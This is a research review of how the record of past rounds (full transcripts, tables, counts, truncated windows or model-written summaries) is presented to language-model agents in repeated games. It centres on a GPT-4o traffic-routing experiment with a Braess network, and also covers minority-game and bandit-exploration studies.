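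Statistics can mislead if they cover fewer rounds than their wording suggests. Fontana and colleagues print an example prompt for round 7 that lists rounds 2 to 6, then gives the number of times each player cooperated and the points each collected "in total". The point totals, 7 for one player and 12 for the other, are the sums for the five listed rounds. They leave out round 1, and the prompt includes no note that they are partial.

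Records with the same amount of information can still differ in order, point of view and formatting. Tewolde and colleagues list the newest round first, while most others start with the oldest. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the player in the third person and asks the model, as an outside observer, to forecast what "Player 1" will do. The program then uses the forecast as the player's move. The point of view may matter, since in the experiments of Akata and colleagues GPT-4 recognized an alternating opponent two rounds earlier as an observer than as a player. The checklist in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* includes other details that experimenters could vary, such as the players' names, timestamps, and whether the record appears in a code block, JSON (a structured data format) or plain text.

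### The model's earlier replies

Goodyear and colleagues compare what they call full-chat and summarized prompts. A full-chat prompt contains the rules, the results of each round and the model's earlier replies, in order. A summarized prompt contains the rules and one message with the results of all earlier rounds. Their model reasoned step by step before each choice, so only the full-chat prompt includes all of its earlier reasoning.

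Suppose the model wrote in round 4 of the example that it would punish the opponent until the opponent cooperated again. The model reads this plan in round 5 if the prompt includes a transcript, but a table shows only that the model defected, so it has to infer the reason or make a new plan. Transcripts also preserve mistakes, so they are not always the better record. If the model misread a payoff in round 2, the error is still in the prompt in round 6.

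Researchers can choose a prompt's layout separately from whether to keep earlier reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the reasons agents had written for their last five rounds without sending the whole conversation. Akata and colleagues allowed only one token per answer, so even a complete record of GPT-4's answers would have contained no reasoning.

Some transcripts contain text that belongs to no round. Part of the software for *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) sends the model its instructions once before round 1, and the model replies with an acknowledgement. This reply stays in the agent's private history for the whole game, although the researchers do not score it and the other player never sees it. Two runs with identical rounds can therefore have different transcripts if the model worded its acknowledgement differently.

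### Summaries by a program or by a model

A program that counts outcomes always produces the same correct text for a given history. A model that writes a summary can make mistakes, and at a temperature above 0 it can produce a different text each time. It can also add a judgment. For the six-round example, it might write "The opponent defected twice but has returned to cooperation" or "The opponent is unreliable and attacked without provocation." Both fit the record, but they suggest different moves in round 7.

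Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, tested model-written summaries in puzzles and navigation tasks without a strategic opponent. After every step, the model that chooses the actions also updates a summary of at most 25 tokens, which replaces the full history in the next prompt. In one example, the full history covers two steps and reports that a fish was 3 steps away and then 4. The summary correctly gives the current distance as 4, but a reader can no longer tell that the distance has grown.

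What a summary retains also depends on what the model reads when writing it. If the model reads only the previous summary and the latest round, it can't recover details it left out earlier. If it reads the full history each time, it can restore a detail that becomes important later, but it has to process the long text that the summary was meant to replace. Wong and colleagues say their extra call reads both the full history and the previous summary.

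### Rewriting, compressing and cutting off

Researchers use the word "summary" for three operations that keep different information about past rounds. Lossless rewriting changes the layout but lets a reader reconstruct the whole history. Lossy compression produces the same text for many different histories. Truncation keeps the latest rounds exactly and deletes all earlier ones.

Six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma have 4⁶ = 4,096 possible histories. A table or a narrative gives a different text for each one, but outcome counts can take only 84 different values, and a window of the last two rounds only 16. With counts or a window, many histories that call for different moves therefore look identical to the model.

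Goodyear and colleagues' summaries mostly rewrite the record of past rounds. In the version with everyone's choices and payoffs, the prompt for round 10 still lists the model's route, the number of drivers on each route and the model's payoff for each of the nine earlier rounds, and omits only the model's replies. Wong and colleagues compress the record into 25-token summaries. Fontana and colleagues keep only the latest ten rounds and then add statistics to them.

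The checklist in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* separates changes to the simulated system from changes to how the prompt presents an unchanged system, but it lists a limit on how many rounds an agent remembers under both. Such a limit fits better with changes to the system, because it changes what a player can know. Liu and colleagues point out that at a history length of 0, a 500-round game is in effect 500 separate one-round games.

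### Which strategies each record permits

The table shows the move each of the four strategies described earlier would give for round 7 of the example, based only on the record in the prompt.

| Record | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Best reply to frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, table or narrative | C | D | C | D |
| Outcome counts | Cannot tell | D | Cannot tell | D |
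| Last two rounds | C | C | C | D |

Outcome counts do not show which round came last. Three CCs, one CD, one DC and one DD can be ordered in 120 ways, and the opponent's latest move is cooperation in 80 of them and defection in 40. Tit-for-tat needs this move, and win-stay lose-shift needs the player's own latest payoff, so neither can be played from the counts. Comparing the counts before and after round 6 would show that round's outcome, but the model no longer has the earlier prompt. Grim trigger can be played from the counts because it depends only on whether the opponent has ever defected.

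The two-round window has the opposite effect. Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift still work because they need only the latest round. Grim trigger should punish the opponent forever for the defection in round 3, but the window no longer includes rounds 3 and 4. A player that applies the rule to the rounds it can see finds no defection and cooperates, so grim trigger now forgives the opponent after two rounds without a defection.

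A player that best replies to the opponent's past frequencies defects in every row because defection is dominant. In the matching game, where both players earn 1 point if they pick the same letter, the window could change the player's choice. If the opponent has picked A, A, A, A, B, B, A's share over the full record is two thirds, so the player picks A. With a window of the last two rounds, B's share is 100 percent, so the player picks B.

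A perfectly consistent player could get around both gaps by inferring the missing information from its own past moves. A grim-trigger player that sees it defected in the previous round could infer that it is still punishing the opponent. A tit-for-tat player that has never deviated from its rule could work out the opponent's latest move from the counts, because CD exceeds DC by one when the opponent has just defected and equals DC when the opponent has just cooperated. Language models can rarely rely on such inferences, because the counts don't confirm that the model has followed one rule since round 1, and a single deviation makes the conclusion unreliable.

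### When a shorter record is enough

Nie and colleagues give a precise condition for a record to be good enough, which they call sufficiency. They state it for bandits, problems named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Write h for the full history, φ(h) for the text made from it, and REG(π) for the expected cumulative regret of a policy π over T rounds, measured against always choosing the option with the highest average reward. The function φ is sufficient if

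lim (T → ∞) [ inf REG(π using φ(h)) / T − inf REG(π using h) / T ] = 0,

where inf stands for the lowest value that any policy of that type can reach. In words, the best policy that reads only the shorter record does as well per round, in the long run, as the best policy that reads everything.

In the simplest bandits, where each option's average reward is fixed, the record needs only the number of times the player has chosen each option, the average reward from each, and the current round. The order of past choices does not matter, because the options do not change or react. Nie and colleagues also test a more processed record, which gives an estimated value for each option and a bonus for rarely tried options. This helped models more than the raw list of choices and rewards.

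In repeated games, the order of past rounds can matter a great deal. Suppose an opponent in the matching game repeats its previous pick 90 percent of the time and switches otherwise. A player that sees the latest pick can copy it and match in 90 percent of rounds. A player that sees only how often the opponent has picked A and B will find both shares close to one half, and will match in about 50 percent of rounds in the long run. These counts are enough for a bandit, and would be enough against an opponent that picks A with a fixed probability of 70 percent, but they are not enough here. Whether a record is sufficient therefore depends on the possible opponents as well as on what the record contains.

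The condition has two weaknesses as a guide to designing prompts. It concerns long-run averages, so a record can be sufficient even if it makes a player lose heavily in the first ten rounds, and many experiments last only that long. It also compares the best possible policies, and a language model may not be able to use what the record contains. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, a list of rounds contained enough to work out the total scores, but Llama 2 often got them wrong until the prompt stated them. Wong and colleagues argue more generally that researchers cannot tell from a record's format whether it works, so they have to test it with the model that will read it.

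### What the records cost

The tokens used for a record add up because the program sends the record again in every round. The prompt for round 40 contains 39 earlier rounds, and one player's 40 prompts contain 780 round entries in total. Suppose, for illustration, that one line in a table takes 30 tokens and one round of transcript, including the model's reasoning, takes 300. The figures below leave out the rules and the model's output.

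| Record | Tokens in the prompt for round 40 | Tokens in all 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 11,700 | 234,000 |
| One line per round | 1,170 | 23,400 |
| Latest ten lines | 300 | 10,350 |
| Model-written summary of 25 tokens | 25 | 975 |

The last row leaves out the extra calls in which a model writes the summary. If the model rereads the whole transcript after each round, as in the design of Wong and colleagues, these calls take in about 235,000 tokens, and the total is slightly higher than for the transcript. If it reads only the previous summary and the latest round, they take in about 12,650. Wong and colleagues report that their summaries shorten the prompt for the next action but raise the total number of tokens.

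The total length of all the prompts in a game grows with the square of the number of rounds, since each new round appears in every later prompt. At 300 tokens a round, a 500-round transcript would overflow GPT-4o's context window, so the experimenter would have to cut it off or compress it. Long prompts may also be harder to use even when they fit. Goodyear et al. and Wong et al. both cite earlier evidence that models have trouble finding relevant details in very long inputs.

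### Why results from different studies are hard to compare

Goodyear and colleagues sort earlier experiments into those that used a chat-style transcript and those that used a summary, and they place Akata and colleagues and Fontana and colleagues in the summary group. But the records used in these two studies have little in common, as the table shows, and five later studies used records that differ from both.

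| Study | Form of the record | Feedback shown | Rounds shown | Model's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Running text | Both players' scores | All | One-token answers |
| Fontana and colleagues | Entry for each round, plus totals | Both players' points | Latest ten | Actions only |
| Tewolde and colleagues | List, newest round first | None | Latest three | Actions only |
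| *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* | One line per round | None | All | Actions only |
| *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* | One line per round | None | Latest ten | Actions only |
| *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* | Table or narrative, with or without statistics | Both players' payoffs | All | Actions only |
| Goodyear and colleagues | Transcript or list of rounds | Payoffs or regrets | All | Complete in transcripts, actions only in lists |

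To isolate the effect of the record, an experiment has to change one choice about how the record is written and keep the others fixed. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* does this for layout, and Liu and colleagues do it for the number of rounds. Goodyear and colleagues ran all eight combinations of their three choices, so they can compare each choice with the others held constant. But their switch from a transcript to a summary changes both the layout and whether the prompt includes the model's earlier reasoning, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two.

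## Full transcript or summary: the traffic-routing experiment

Goodyear and colleagues had 18 copies of GPT-4o act as drivers, each picking a route through a small road network in each of 40 rounds. In this game they tested all eight combinations of their three choices: a full transcript or a round-by-round summary, everyone's actions or only the driver's own, and payoffs or regrets. They took the networks from *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009), an experiment with people, so they could compare GPT-4o with human drivers as well as with the equilibrium.

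### The two road networks

In the two-route network, 18 drivers travel from O to D, either through a junction L (the upper route) or through a junction R (the lower route). Each route has one narrow road, which costs 10 points for every driver on it, and one wide road, which costs 210 points however many drivers use it. Each driver receives 400 points per round and keeps whatever is left after the trip. If n drivers take a route, each of them keeps

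400 − (10n + 210) = 190 − 10n.

With nine drivers on each route, everyone pays 300 and keeps 100. A driver who switched alone would be the tenth on the other route and pay 310, so nobody gains by switching. No other split is stable. At ten and eight, for example, one of the ten could cut their cost from 310 to 300 by moving. Theory therefore predicts nine drivers on each route, but not which nine. There is also an equilibrium in which every driver chooses a route by tossing a fair coin.

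The bridge network adds a free road from L to R. Drivers can now go O, L, R, D, which uses both narrow roads and neither wide one. A driver at L can pay 210 for the wide road to D, or cross the bridge and take the narrow road from R. The narrow road costs at most 10 × 18 = 180, so the bridge saves at least 30 points whatever the others do. The same is true for the lower route. The bridge route is therefore a dominant strategy, and in the only equilibrium all 18 drivers take it. (Goodyear and colleagues call it weakly dominant, but with 18 drivers it is always strictly cheaper.) Each driver then pays 180 + 180 = 360 and keeps 40. A driver who switched to another route while the others stayed would pay 390.

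The extra road has raised each driver's cost from 300 to 360. This is Braess's paradox, named after Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968. The effect depends on the number of drivers. With ten instead of 18, the bridge would lower each driver's cost from 260 to 200.

The bridge network is a social dilemma, with the bridge as the defecting move. If the 18 drivers ignored the bridge and split evenly between the other two routes, each would keep 100 points, but a driver who then took the bridge alone would lose 90 + 100 = 190 points and keep 210. In the two-route network nobody is tempted to exploit anyone, and the difficulty is that drivers in the same position have to choose different routes.

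### How people drove

An earlier paper, *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007), describes the procedure of the human experiment. Six groups of 18 American students played both networks for 40 rounds each, and three groups started with the bridge network. After each round, the players learned how many drivers had taken each route and their own earnings. In the two-route network, the groups averaged almost exactly nine drivers per route. In the bridge network, all players in all six groups were on the bridge route by round 40. Because this took time, the route averaged 14.82 drivers over the 40 rounds.

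Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight groups of 18 students in Japan and got similar results. The students averaged about 95 points a round in the two-route network and, depending on the condition, between 47 and 59 in the bridge network. Before trying the bridge network, 83 of the 144 students said they would prefer to play it, and after 40 rounds 10 did.

### How GPT-4o drove

Each driver was a separate session of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at temperature 1. The instructions followed those of the human experiment: they gave the cost of every road, the number of drivers (18) and the number of rounds (40), and told the model to maximise its payoff. Different groups played the two networks, so no driver had experience of the other network.

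Before round 1 there is no history, so the eight versions could differ only from round 2 onwards. The paper gives each version a code. F stands for the full transcript and S for the summary, P for payoffs and R for regrets, E for everyone's actions and O for the driver's own. F-PE is thus a transcript with everyone's actions and payoffs. (One overview figure in the paper attaches O to the versions with everyone's actions, but the example prompts and the results use it for own actions only.)

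### Seventeen drivers on one route

If 17 drivers take the upper route and one takes the lower, each of the 17 keeps 190 − 170 = 20 points and the lone driver keeps 180. If one of the 17 had taken the lower route instead, two drivers would have shared it and each would have kept 170. Each of the 17 therefore has a regret of 170 − 20 = 150 points. For a crowded route with n drivers, the regret is 20n − 190, which is 10 points at ten drivers.

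All 18 copies of the model now read about this round. For the 17 on the upper route, the obvious conclusion is to switch, since their route was full and the lower one was nearly empty. If all of them do, the lower route has at least 17 drivers in the next round, and they then have the same reason to switch back. Only eight should have moved, but the 17 have nearly identical prompts, and nothing in those prompts indicates which eight.

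Goodyear and colleagues point out that this is a potential game, in which players who keep choosing the best reply to the current situation end up in an equilibrium. That holds if the players move one at a time. From a split of 17 and 1 drivers, the first move would make it 16 and 2, and after eight moves it would be 9 and 9. When all the drivers move at once, the same rule sends them back and forth between the routes.

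An example prompt in the paper shows this pattern, with 13 drivers on the lower route in round 1, one in round 2 and 14 in round 3.

The average number of drivers on each route can hide large swings between rounds. If 17 drivers switched routes together every round for 40 rounds, and the remaining driver always took the other route, each route would average nine drivers, as in equilibrium. Yet each of the 17 would keep 20 points a round instead of 100. Such a driver's per-round regrets would total 6,000 points. Cumulative regret would be 3,000, because a driver who had stayed on one route throughout would have kept 20 points in half of the rounds and 170 in the other half.

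The spread around the average shows whether this is happening. If one route has 9 + x drivers and the other 9 − x, the average payoff of the group is

100 − (10/9)x².

An even split gives 100 points, a split of 10 and 8 gives 98.9, and a split of 17 and 1 gives 28.9. In the next table, the spread is the standard deviation of the number of drivers on a route, and the last column is the formula's average payoff for that spread.

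| Code | Record | Actions shown | Feedback | Drivers on upper route | Spread | Implied payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-PE | Transcript | Everyone's | Payoffs | 9.03 | 7.26 | 41 |
| F-PO | Transcript | Own | Payoffs | 8.97 | 7.24 | 42 |
| F-RE | Transcript | Everyone's | Regrets | 8.98 | 6.71 | 50 |
| F-RO | Transcript | Own | Regrets | 8.79 | 7.99 | 29 |
| S-PE | Summary | Everyone's | Payoffs | 8.90 | 3.52 | 86 |
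| S-PO | Summary | Own | Payoffs | 9.35 | 2.27 | 94 |
| S-RE | Summary | Everyone's | Regrets | 8.75 | 2.94 | 90 |
| S-RO | Summary | Own | Regrets | 7.86 | 2.11 | 94 |

Goodyear and colleagues label the spreads "standard errors", but the spreads are far too large for that, since the averages are within 0.3 of nine in every transcript version. The spreads do fit the paper's figures for the emptier route, which carried about 15 percent of the drivers (roughly three of the 18) with transcripts and about 40 percent (roughly seven) with summaries.

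The transcript groups herded, even though their averages were very close to equilibrium and closer than those of S-RO. The summaries largely stopped the herding but did not produce an even split of nine drivers on each route. Eighteen drivers tossing coins would have a spread of 2.12 and would leave 41 percent of the drivers on the emptier route on average, so the best summary groups did about as well as coin-tossers. The example summaries open by telling the driver that it is "agent 0". If the drivers were numbered 0 to 17, they could have split evenly in round 1 by sending even numbers down one route and odd numbers down the other. The spreads show that the summary groups found no such rule.

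### Herding in other games

People don't herd like this, partly because they don't all react in the same way. *Experiments and Simulations on Day-to-Day Route Choice-Behaviour* (Selten, Schreckenberg and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment in which groups of 18 people chose between a main road and a side road for 200 rounds. In equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and six take the side road. The number on the side road fluctuated until the end, but its standard deviation was only 1.5 to 1.9 in each of the 12 sessions. About 44 percent of the players were direct responders, who tended to leave a road after a poor payoff. Another 14 percent did the opposite, apparently because they expected others to leave the crowded road, and the rest fitted neither type.

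*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) draws the same lesson from older work on crowding games, in which groups were efficient because their members behaved differently from one another, not because each member was sophisticated. If that lesson holds, better models would not necessarily herd less.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, ran a repeated minority game with 11 agents. In each round, every agent picked one of two sides, and the smaller side won. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When only one agent ran Pro, it had a small and noisy advantage over the Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents there was no advantage, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the Flash-Lite agents.

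Their explanation is a short calculation. Suppose each weak agent leans towards one side with probability ½ + ε, and each strong agent notices the lean and picks the opposite side with probability q. If strong agents make up a share f of the players, the weak ones pull the total towards their side with a force of 2ε(1 − f), and the strong ones pull it back with a force of (2q − 1)f. The strong agents win until the two forces are equal, at

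f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the formula predicts that the strong agents lose their advantage when they make up a quarter of the players. Beyond that share, they form the crowd themselves. In the pilot, the advantage vanished at a share of about 0.13. The formula predicted 0.14, but with so few agents the prediction ranges from 0.07 to 0.25. The evidence that Pro read the crowd is weaker, since a shared rule that ignored the crowd produced the same reversal.

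Chong and colleagues also tried to reduce herding by giving every agent a private random number each round, which it could use like a coin toss. The agents' choices became less alike at two of the three shares tested, but the advantage did not return, and few choices followed the number. A group of models may therefore be unable to reach the coin-toss equilibrium of the two-route network even when each model is given a random number.

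There is some evidence that newer models handle the two-player version of the problem better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single rounds without communication and told them that the other player was the same model. With several open-weight models, both copies picked the same action when they should have picked different ones. These models scored below −0.5 on a scale where −1 is the worst outcome, 0 the equilibrium and 1 the best. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored well above 0 in the same games, but Sinishaw and colleagues left them out of the games with four to six players because of the cost. Most of the open-weight models scored below the equilibrium in the congestion games of that size, which are the closest to the road networks.

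### Eight records and one bridge

In the bridge network, all drivers can take the same route because one is always cheapest, and the rules in the prompt are enough to work out which. Even so, the number of drivers who took the bridge route differed greatly between versions. The table gives the average for each version over the 40 rounds.

| Code | Record | Actions shown | Feedback | Drivers on the bridge route |
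|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-PE | Transcript | Everyone's | Payoffs | 4.74 |
| F-PO | Transcript | Own | Payoffs | 8.25 |
| F-RE | Transcript | Everyone's | Regrets | 9.90 |
| F-RO | Transcript | Own | Regrets | 17.52 |
| S-PE | Summary | Everyone's | Payoffs | 10.88 |
| S-PO | Summary | Own | Payoffs | 15.90 |
| S-RE | Summary | Everyone's | Regrets | 17.36 |
| S-RO | Summary | Own | Regrets | 17.71 |
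| People | | | | 14.82 |
| Equilibrium | | | | 18 |

If drivers picked among the three routes at random, six would take the bridge, so the F-PE drivers did worse than chance at finding the dominant route. S-RO drivers, by contrast, missed the bridge about 12 times in the 720 choices of a game. A single round of random choices would produce that many misses, so these groups must have reached the equilibrium almost at once.

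Goodyear and colleagues call the advantage of summaries their clearest finding, and the combined results from the two networks support this. In the bridge network alone, the type of feedback mattered just as much. Averaged over the other choices, replacing a transcript with a summary added 5.4 drivers to the bridge route, replacing payoffs with regrets added 5.7, and hiding the other drivers' actions added 4.1. These gains cannot be added together, because no group can have more than 18 drivers on the bridge. The summary added between six and eight drivers in three of the four comparisons, but only 0.2 when the record showed the driver's own actions and regrets.

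Regrets work so well here because they favor the bridge route in every round. If the drivers split evenly over the three routes, each narrow road carries 12 of them. Drivers on the bridge route then pay 240 and keep 160, and the others pay 330 and keep 70. As more drivers use the bridge, its payoff falls, and once everyone uses it they keep only 40. A driver who sees payoffs may then wrongly decide to switch, because the record doesn't show that any other route would now pay only 10. Regret is 0 after every trip over the bridge and between 30 and 200 after every other trip, whatever the other drivers do.

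The drivers' written reasoning is consistent with this. Goodyear and colleagues found that drivers shown payoffs worried about congestion, while drivers shown regrets settled on the route whose regrets had been low. One driver in the S-PE version considered avoiding the bridge in case everyone else reasoned the same way and chose it. Information about the other drivers encouraged such speculation, which often led to the wrong choice.

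In the bridge network, a list of an agent's own regrets effectively reveals the correct route, so the result is better evidence that GPT-4o can follow a clear signal in its record than that it can learn a game from experience.

Goodyear and colleagues also simulated two standard learning algorithms in the same game, 50 times each. With multiplicative weights update, which uses the payoffs of all routes after each round, an average of 13.87 drivers took the bridge. With EXP3, which uses only the payoff of the route taken, the average was 13.81. GPT-4o with the S-RO record came closer to equilibrium than either algorithm.

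This comparison is weak evidence of GPT-4o's ability to learn, because the algorithms' speed depends on their settings, and they start without knowing the rules, while GPT-4o can read them in its prompt. The EXP3 figure is also inconsistent with the paper's stated exploration rate of 0.75. In the standard algorithm, that rate makes three quarters of all choices random, so with three routes, no route could attract more than half of the drivers (nine) on average. The simulation must therefore have differed from the standard version.

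### Regret, switching and Kendall's tau

The other measures gave mostly similar results. With summaries, average regret was four to five times lower than with transcripts in the two-route network and close to zero in the bridge network.

Drivers also switched routes less often with summaries and when they saw only their own actions. In the two-route network, S-RO drivers switched far less than the two learning algorithms, although the split between routes was similar. One S-RO driver explained that it stayed on the lower route because its regret there had been consistently small. That fits the average split in this version, about eight drivers on the upper route and ten on the lower. At that split, each driver on the lower route has a regret of only 10 points, apparently too little to make them switch.

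Goodyear and colleagues used Kendall's tau to test whether groups approached the equilibrium over time. They first gave each round a deviation score, which adds up the differences between the number of drivers on each route and the equilibrium number. In the two-route network, where the equilibrium is nine drivers per route, a split of 17 and one scores 8 + 8 = 16. Tau compares every pair of rounds, 780 pairs in a 40-round game, and checks whether the later round scores higher or lower. It is −1 if the group moves closer to the equilibrium in every round, +1 if it moves away in every round, and about 0 if there is no trend.

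In the two-route network, tau was negative for all four summary versions. For the transcripts, it was close to zero and varied widely between runs. In the bridge network, tau was most negative for the summaries, but it was also clearly negative for transcripts that reported regrets.

Tau measures the trend toward equilibrium rather than how close the group is to it, so some of its rankings are strange. Among the transcript versions in the two-route network, F-RO had the best tau, which Goodyear and colleagues take as a sign that regrets encourage convergence. But F-RO also had the largest spread of all eight versions, 7.99, so its drivers herded the most. In the bridge network, two F-RO runs had the same deviation score in all 40 rounds, which leaves tau undefined. The likely reason is that everyone took the bridge from the start, since this version averaged 17.52 drivers on it. If so, the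 calculation dropped two of the best runs. Goodyear and colleagues caution against interpreting tau for groups that start at the equilibrium or never reach it.

### What the summary changes

The summaries kept the results of every past round, so having less information about the game does not explain why GPT-4o did better with them. But they changed the layout, removed the model's earlier reasoning, and made the prompt much shorter, all at the same time. The difference in length grew with every round.

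Any of these could explain the herding. Goodyear and colleagues read some of the chats and concluded that drivers with transcripts tended to consider only the previous round. One driver saw that the upper route had been crowded, predicted that many drivers would move to the lower route, and moved there too.

The transcript may encourage this because it contains the model's replies from earlier rounds. Each reply analyses the round just before it, and the model may carry on in the same style. Or the model may find it harder to compare results that are scattered over a long conversation. The evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, since it consists of the reasons that one driver gave in the last round of one run of each version. Goodyear and colleagues describe it as anecdotal.

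Two further versions of the experiment would help. One would use a transcript in which the program cuts each earlier reply down to the chosen route. If the herding disappeared, the cause would be the old reasoning, or at least the space it takes up. The other would use a list of rounds that includes the reasons the driver gave at the time. Goodyear and colleagues ran neither, so their result supports giving the model a list of rounds rather than a chat with all its reasoning, but does not show that models play better with less information about past rounds.

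In the two-route network, a driver can work out from its own payoff how many drivers took each route. A driver who kept 20 points, for example, can infer that 17 drivers took the same route and one took the other. The record of everyone's actions (S-PE) is therefore no more informative than the record of the driver's own actions (S-PO), but the spread was 3.52 with S-PE and 2.27 with S-PO. If that difference isn't chance, it comes from what the record states explicitly. In the bridge network, the own-action record does contain less, because a driver on the upper route can't tell from its payoff how the drivers who used the same narrow road divided between the upper route and the bridge.

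The F-RO version's performance also depended heavily on the network. In the bridge network, where one route was always best, the regrets made up for the faults of the transcript, and F-RO was almost as good as the best summary. They did so there but not in the two-route network, where F-RO was the worst of the eight versions, with an implied payoff of 29 points, because 17 drivers at once saw from a regret of 150 that they should have taken the other route.

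### Closer to equilibrium, further from people

Goodyear and colleagues judge the versions mainly by their distance from the equilibrium. Researchers who use models to imitate people need a different measure. *Agentic large language models for day to day route choices* (2025), for example, proposes using simulated travelers to predict how drivers respond to new transport policies.

S-PO came closest to the human average of 14.82 drivers on the bridge, with 15.90. The four records with the highest counts all exceeded the human average, S-RO by the most. The people in the experiment saw everyone's route counts and their own payoffs, which corresponds to the E and P versions rather than S-PO. With that information, people reached the equilibrium within 40 rounds, but GPT-4o stayed far short of it, putting 10.88 drivers on the bridge when it had a summary and 4.74 when it had a transcript.

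People also respond differently from GPT-4o to information about others. Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, had ten groups of 18 students play a larger road network with two bridges for 60 rounds. Five groups saw everyone's choices and payoffs, and the other five learned only how many drivers had shared their own route and what they had earned. The groups with less information moved towards the equilibrium more slowly, but the two conditions differed little by the last ten rounds. With GPT-4o, hiding other drivers' actions brought the group closer to the equilibrium in every comparison in the bridge network. In the two-road experiment of Selten and colleagues, people who knew only their own travel time changed roads more often, apparently because they had to try the other road to find out how long it took. GPT-4o drivers who saw only their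 own actions changed routes less.

In Gisches and Rapoport's experiment, the student groups with less information learned more slowly but earned more, 62.9 points a round compared with 56.6, because the equilibrium in a Braess network gives everyone a low payoff. Slower learning is also an advantage for GPT-4o in the bridge network. If the average S-RO split had held in every round, its drivers would have kept about 43 points each, compared with about 64 for the human split and 100 for an even split between the two old routes. Goodyear and colleagues found lower payoffs with summaries than with transcripts in the bridge network, but much higher payoffs with summaries in the two-route network, where the equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group. A developer who wants a group of agents to do well together would therefore choose the S-RO record for the two-route network and might avoid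 it for the bridge network.

These results come from one version of one model, now more than two years old, and from networks where the theory gives an unusually clean answer. Goodyear and colleagues suggest testing reasoning models and other games, and note that reasoning models were expensive to run this way.

The results might not carry over to the same bridge network with more traffic. Aoki and colleagues note that with 24 drivers the bridge is no longer a dominant strategy. If all 24 took it, each would have a travel cost of 480, while a driver who switched to the upper route would have a cost of 450. Taking the bridge would then sometimes produce a regret of 30, and the drivers would again have to work out who should leave it.

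## Statistics, tables and model-written summaries in other tests

In the routing game, GPT-4o came much closer to equilibrium with a list of past rounds than with a full transcript. Other researchers have changed the record in other tasks and with other models, with results ranging from a clear gain to no measurable effect. The results depend partly on whether a program or the model itself writes the summary.

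### Averages for a bandit player

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B on bandits, which involve no opponent. In the main task, the model chose one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. One button gave 1 point with probability 0.6, and the other four did so with probability 0.4. A good player presses every button often enough to find the best one and then mostly stays with it.

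A greedy player, who always presses the button with the highest average so far, often fails at this. Suppose the player starts by pressing each button once. The best button gives no reward on that first press with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87. Both happen in about 35 percent of runs. The player then never presses the best button again, because its average stays at 0 while the average of a button that has given a reward can fall but never reach 0.

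Krishnamurthy and colleagues say a run has a suffix failure at round t if the player never chooses the best option from round t to the end. Playing more rounds does not help such a player, because it gets no new evidence about an option it never chooses. They counted these failures at the halfway point because total rewards over 100 rounds were too noisy to separate good players from bad ones in 10 or 20 runs.

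They varied five features of the prompt: the cover story (buttons or advertisements), a hint about the need to explore, the form of the history, whether the model returned one option or a probability for each, and whether it reasoned before answering. Each feature had two versions, which gave 32 designs. The history was either a list of every round or a summary that gave the number of presses and the average reward for each button. Because GPT-4 was expensive, they tested it in only ten configurations in the main task, with ten runs each. The table shows some of these configurations, all at temperature 0, with two standard algorithms for comparison.

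| Player | Runs with a suffix failure at halfway | Rounds in which it chose the highest average so far |
|---|---|---|
| List of rounds, no hint, no reasoning | 50% | 52% |
| Averages, no hint, no reasoning | 60% | 99% |
| List of rounds with hint | 70% | 59% |
| List of rounds with reasoning | 50% | 78% |
| Averages with hint and reasoning | 30% | 93% |
| Averages with hint, reasoning and a reminder to reason | 0% | 69% |
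| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling, a standard exploring algorithm | 1% | 62% |

Only GPT-4 given averages, the hint and the reminder to reason explored well. Two other GPT-4 configurations avoided suffix failures, but only by pressing all the buttons about equally often until the end. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout.

The averages alone did not help. They made GPT-4 almost perfectly greedy, probably because a line such as "pressed once, average reward 0" makes a button look bad without any reminder of how little evidence there is.

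To isolate the effect of the averages, Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced them with the list of rounds, kept the hint and the reminder, and ran both versions 40 times for 200 rounds each. Suffix failures occurred in 12 percent of runs with the list and 3 percent with the averages, or about five runs against one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The median reward was higher with the list, at 0.65 against 0.54, on a scale where 0 means always pressing a worse button and 1 means always pressing the best one. The evidence that averages work better than a plain list is therefore weaker than the result's reputation suggests.

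### Bandits with later models

Nie and colleagues repeated the comparison on 16 bandit tasks with 30 runs each. They scored each model by its win rate, the share of comparisons with other models and methods in which it earned a significantly higher reward. With averages, the win rate of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45.5 to 60.0 percent and that of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 27.7 to 34.8 percent, while that of the smaller Gemma 9B fell from 10.5 to 5.3 percent.

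The models could score better without exploring. When shown averages, Flash chose the best option 9.3 percent of the time over the first 100 rounds and 10.7 percent over 1,000. These tasks had 5 or 20 options, so a player choosing at random would have done about as well. UCB, a standard algorithm, rose from 32.7 to 65.0 percent.

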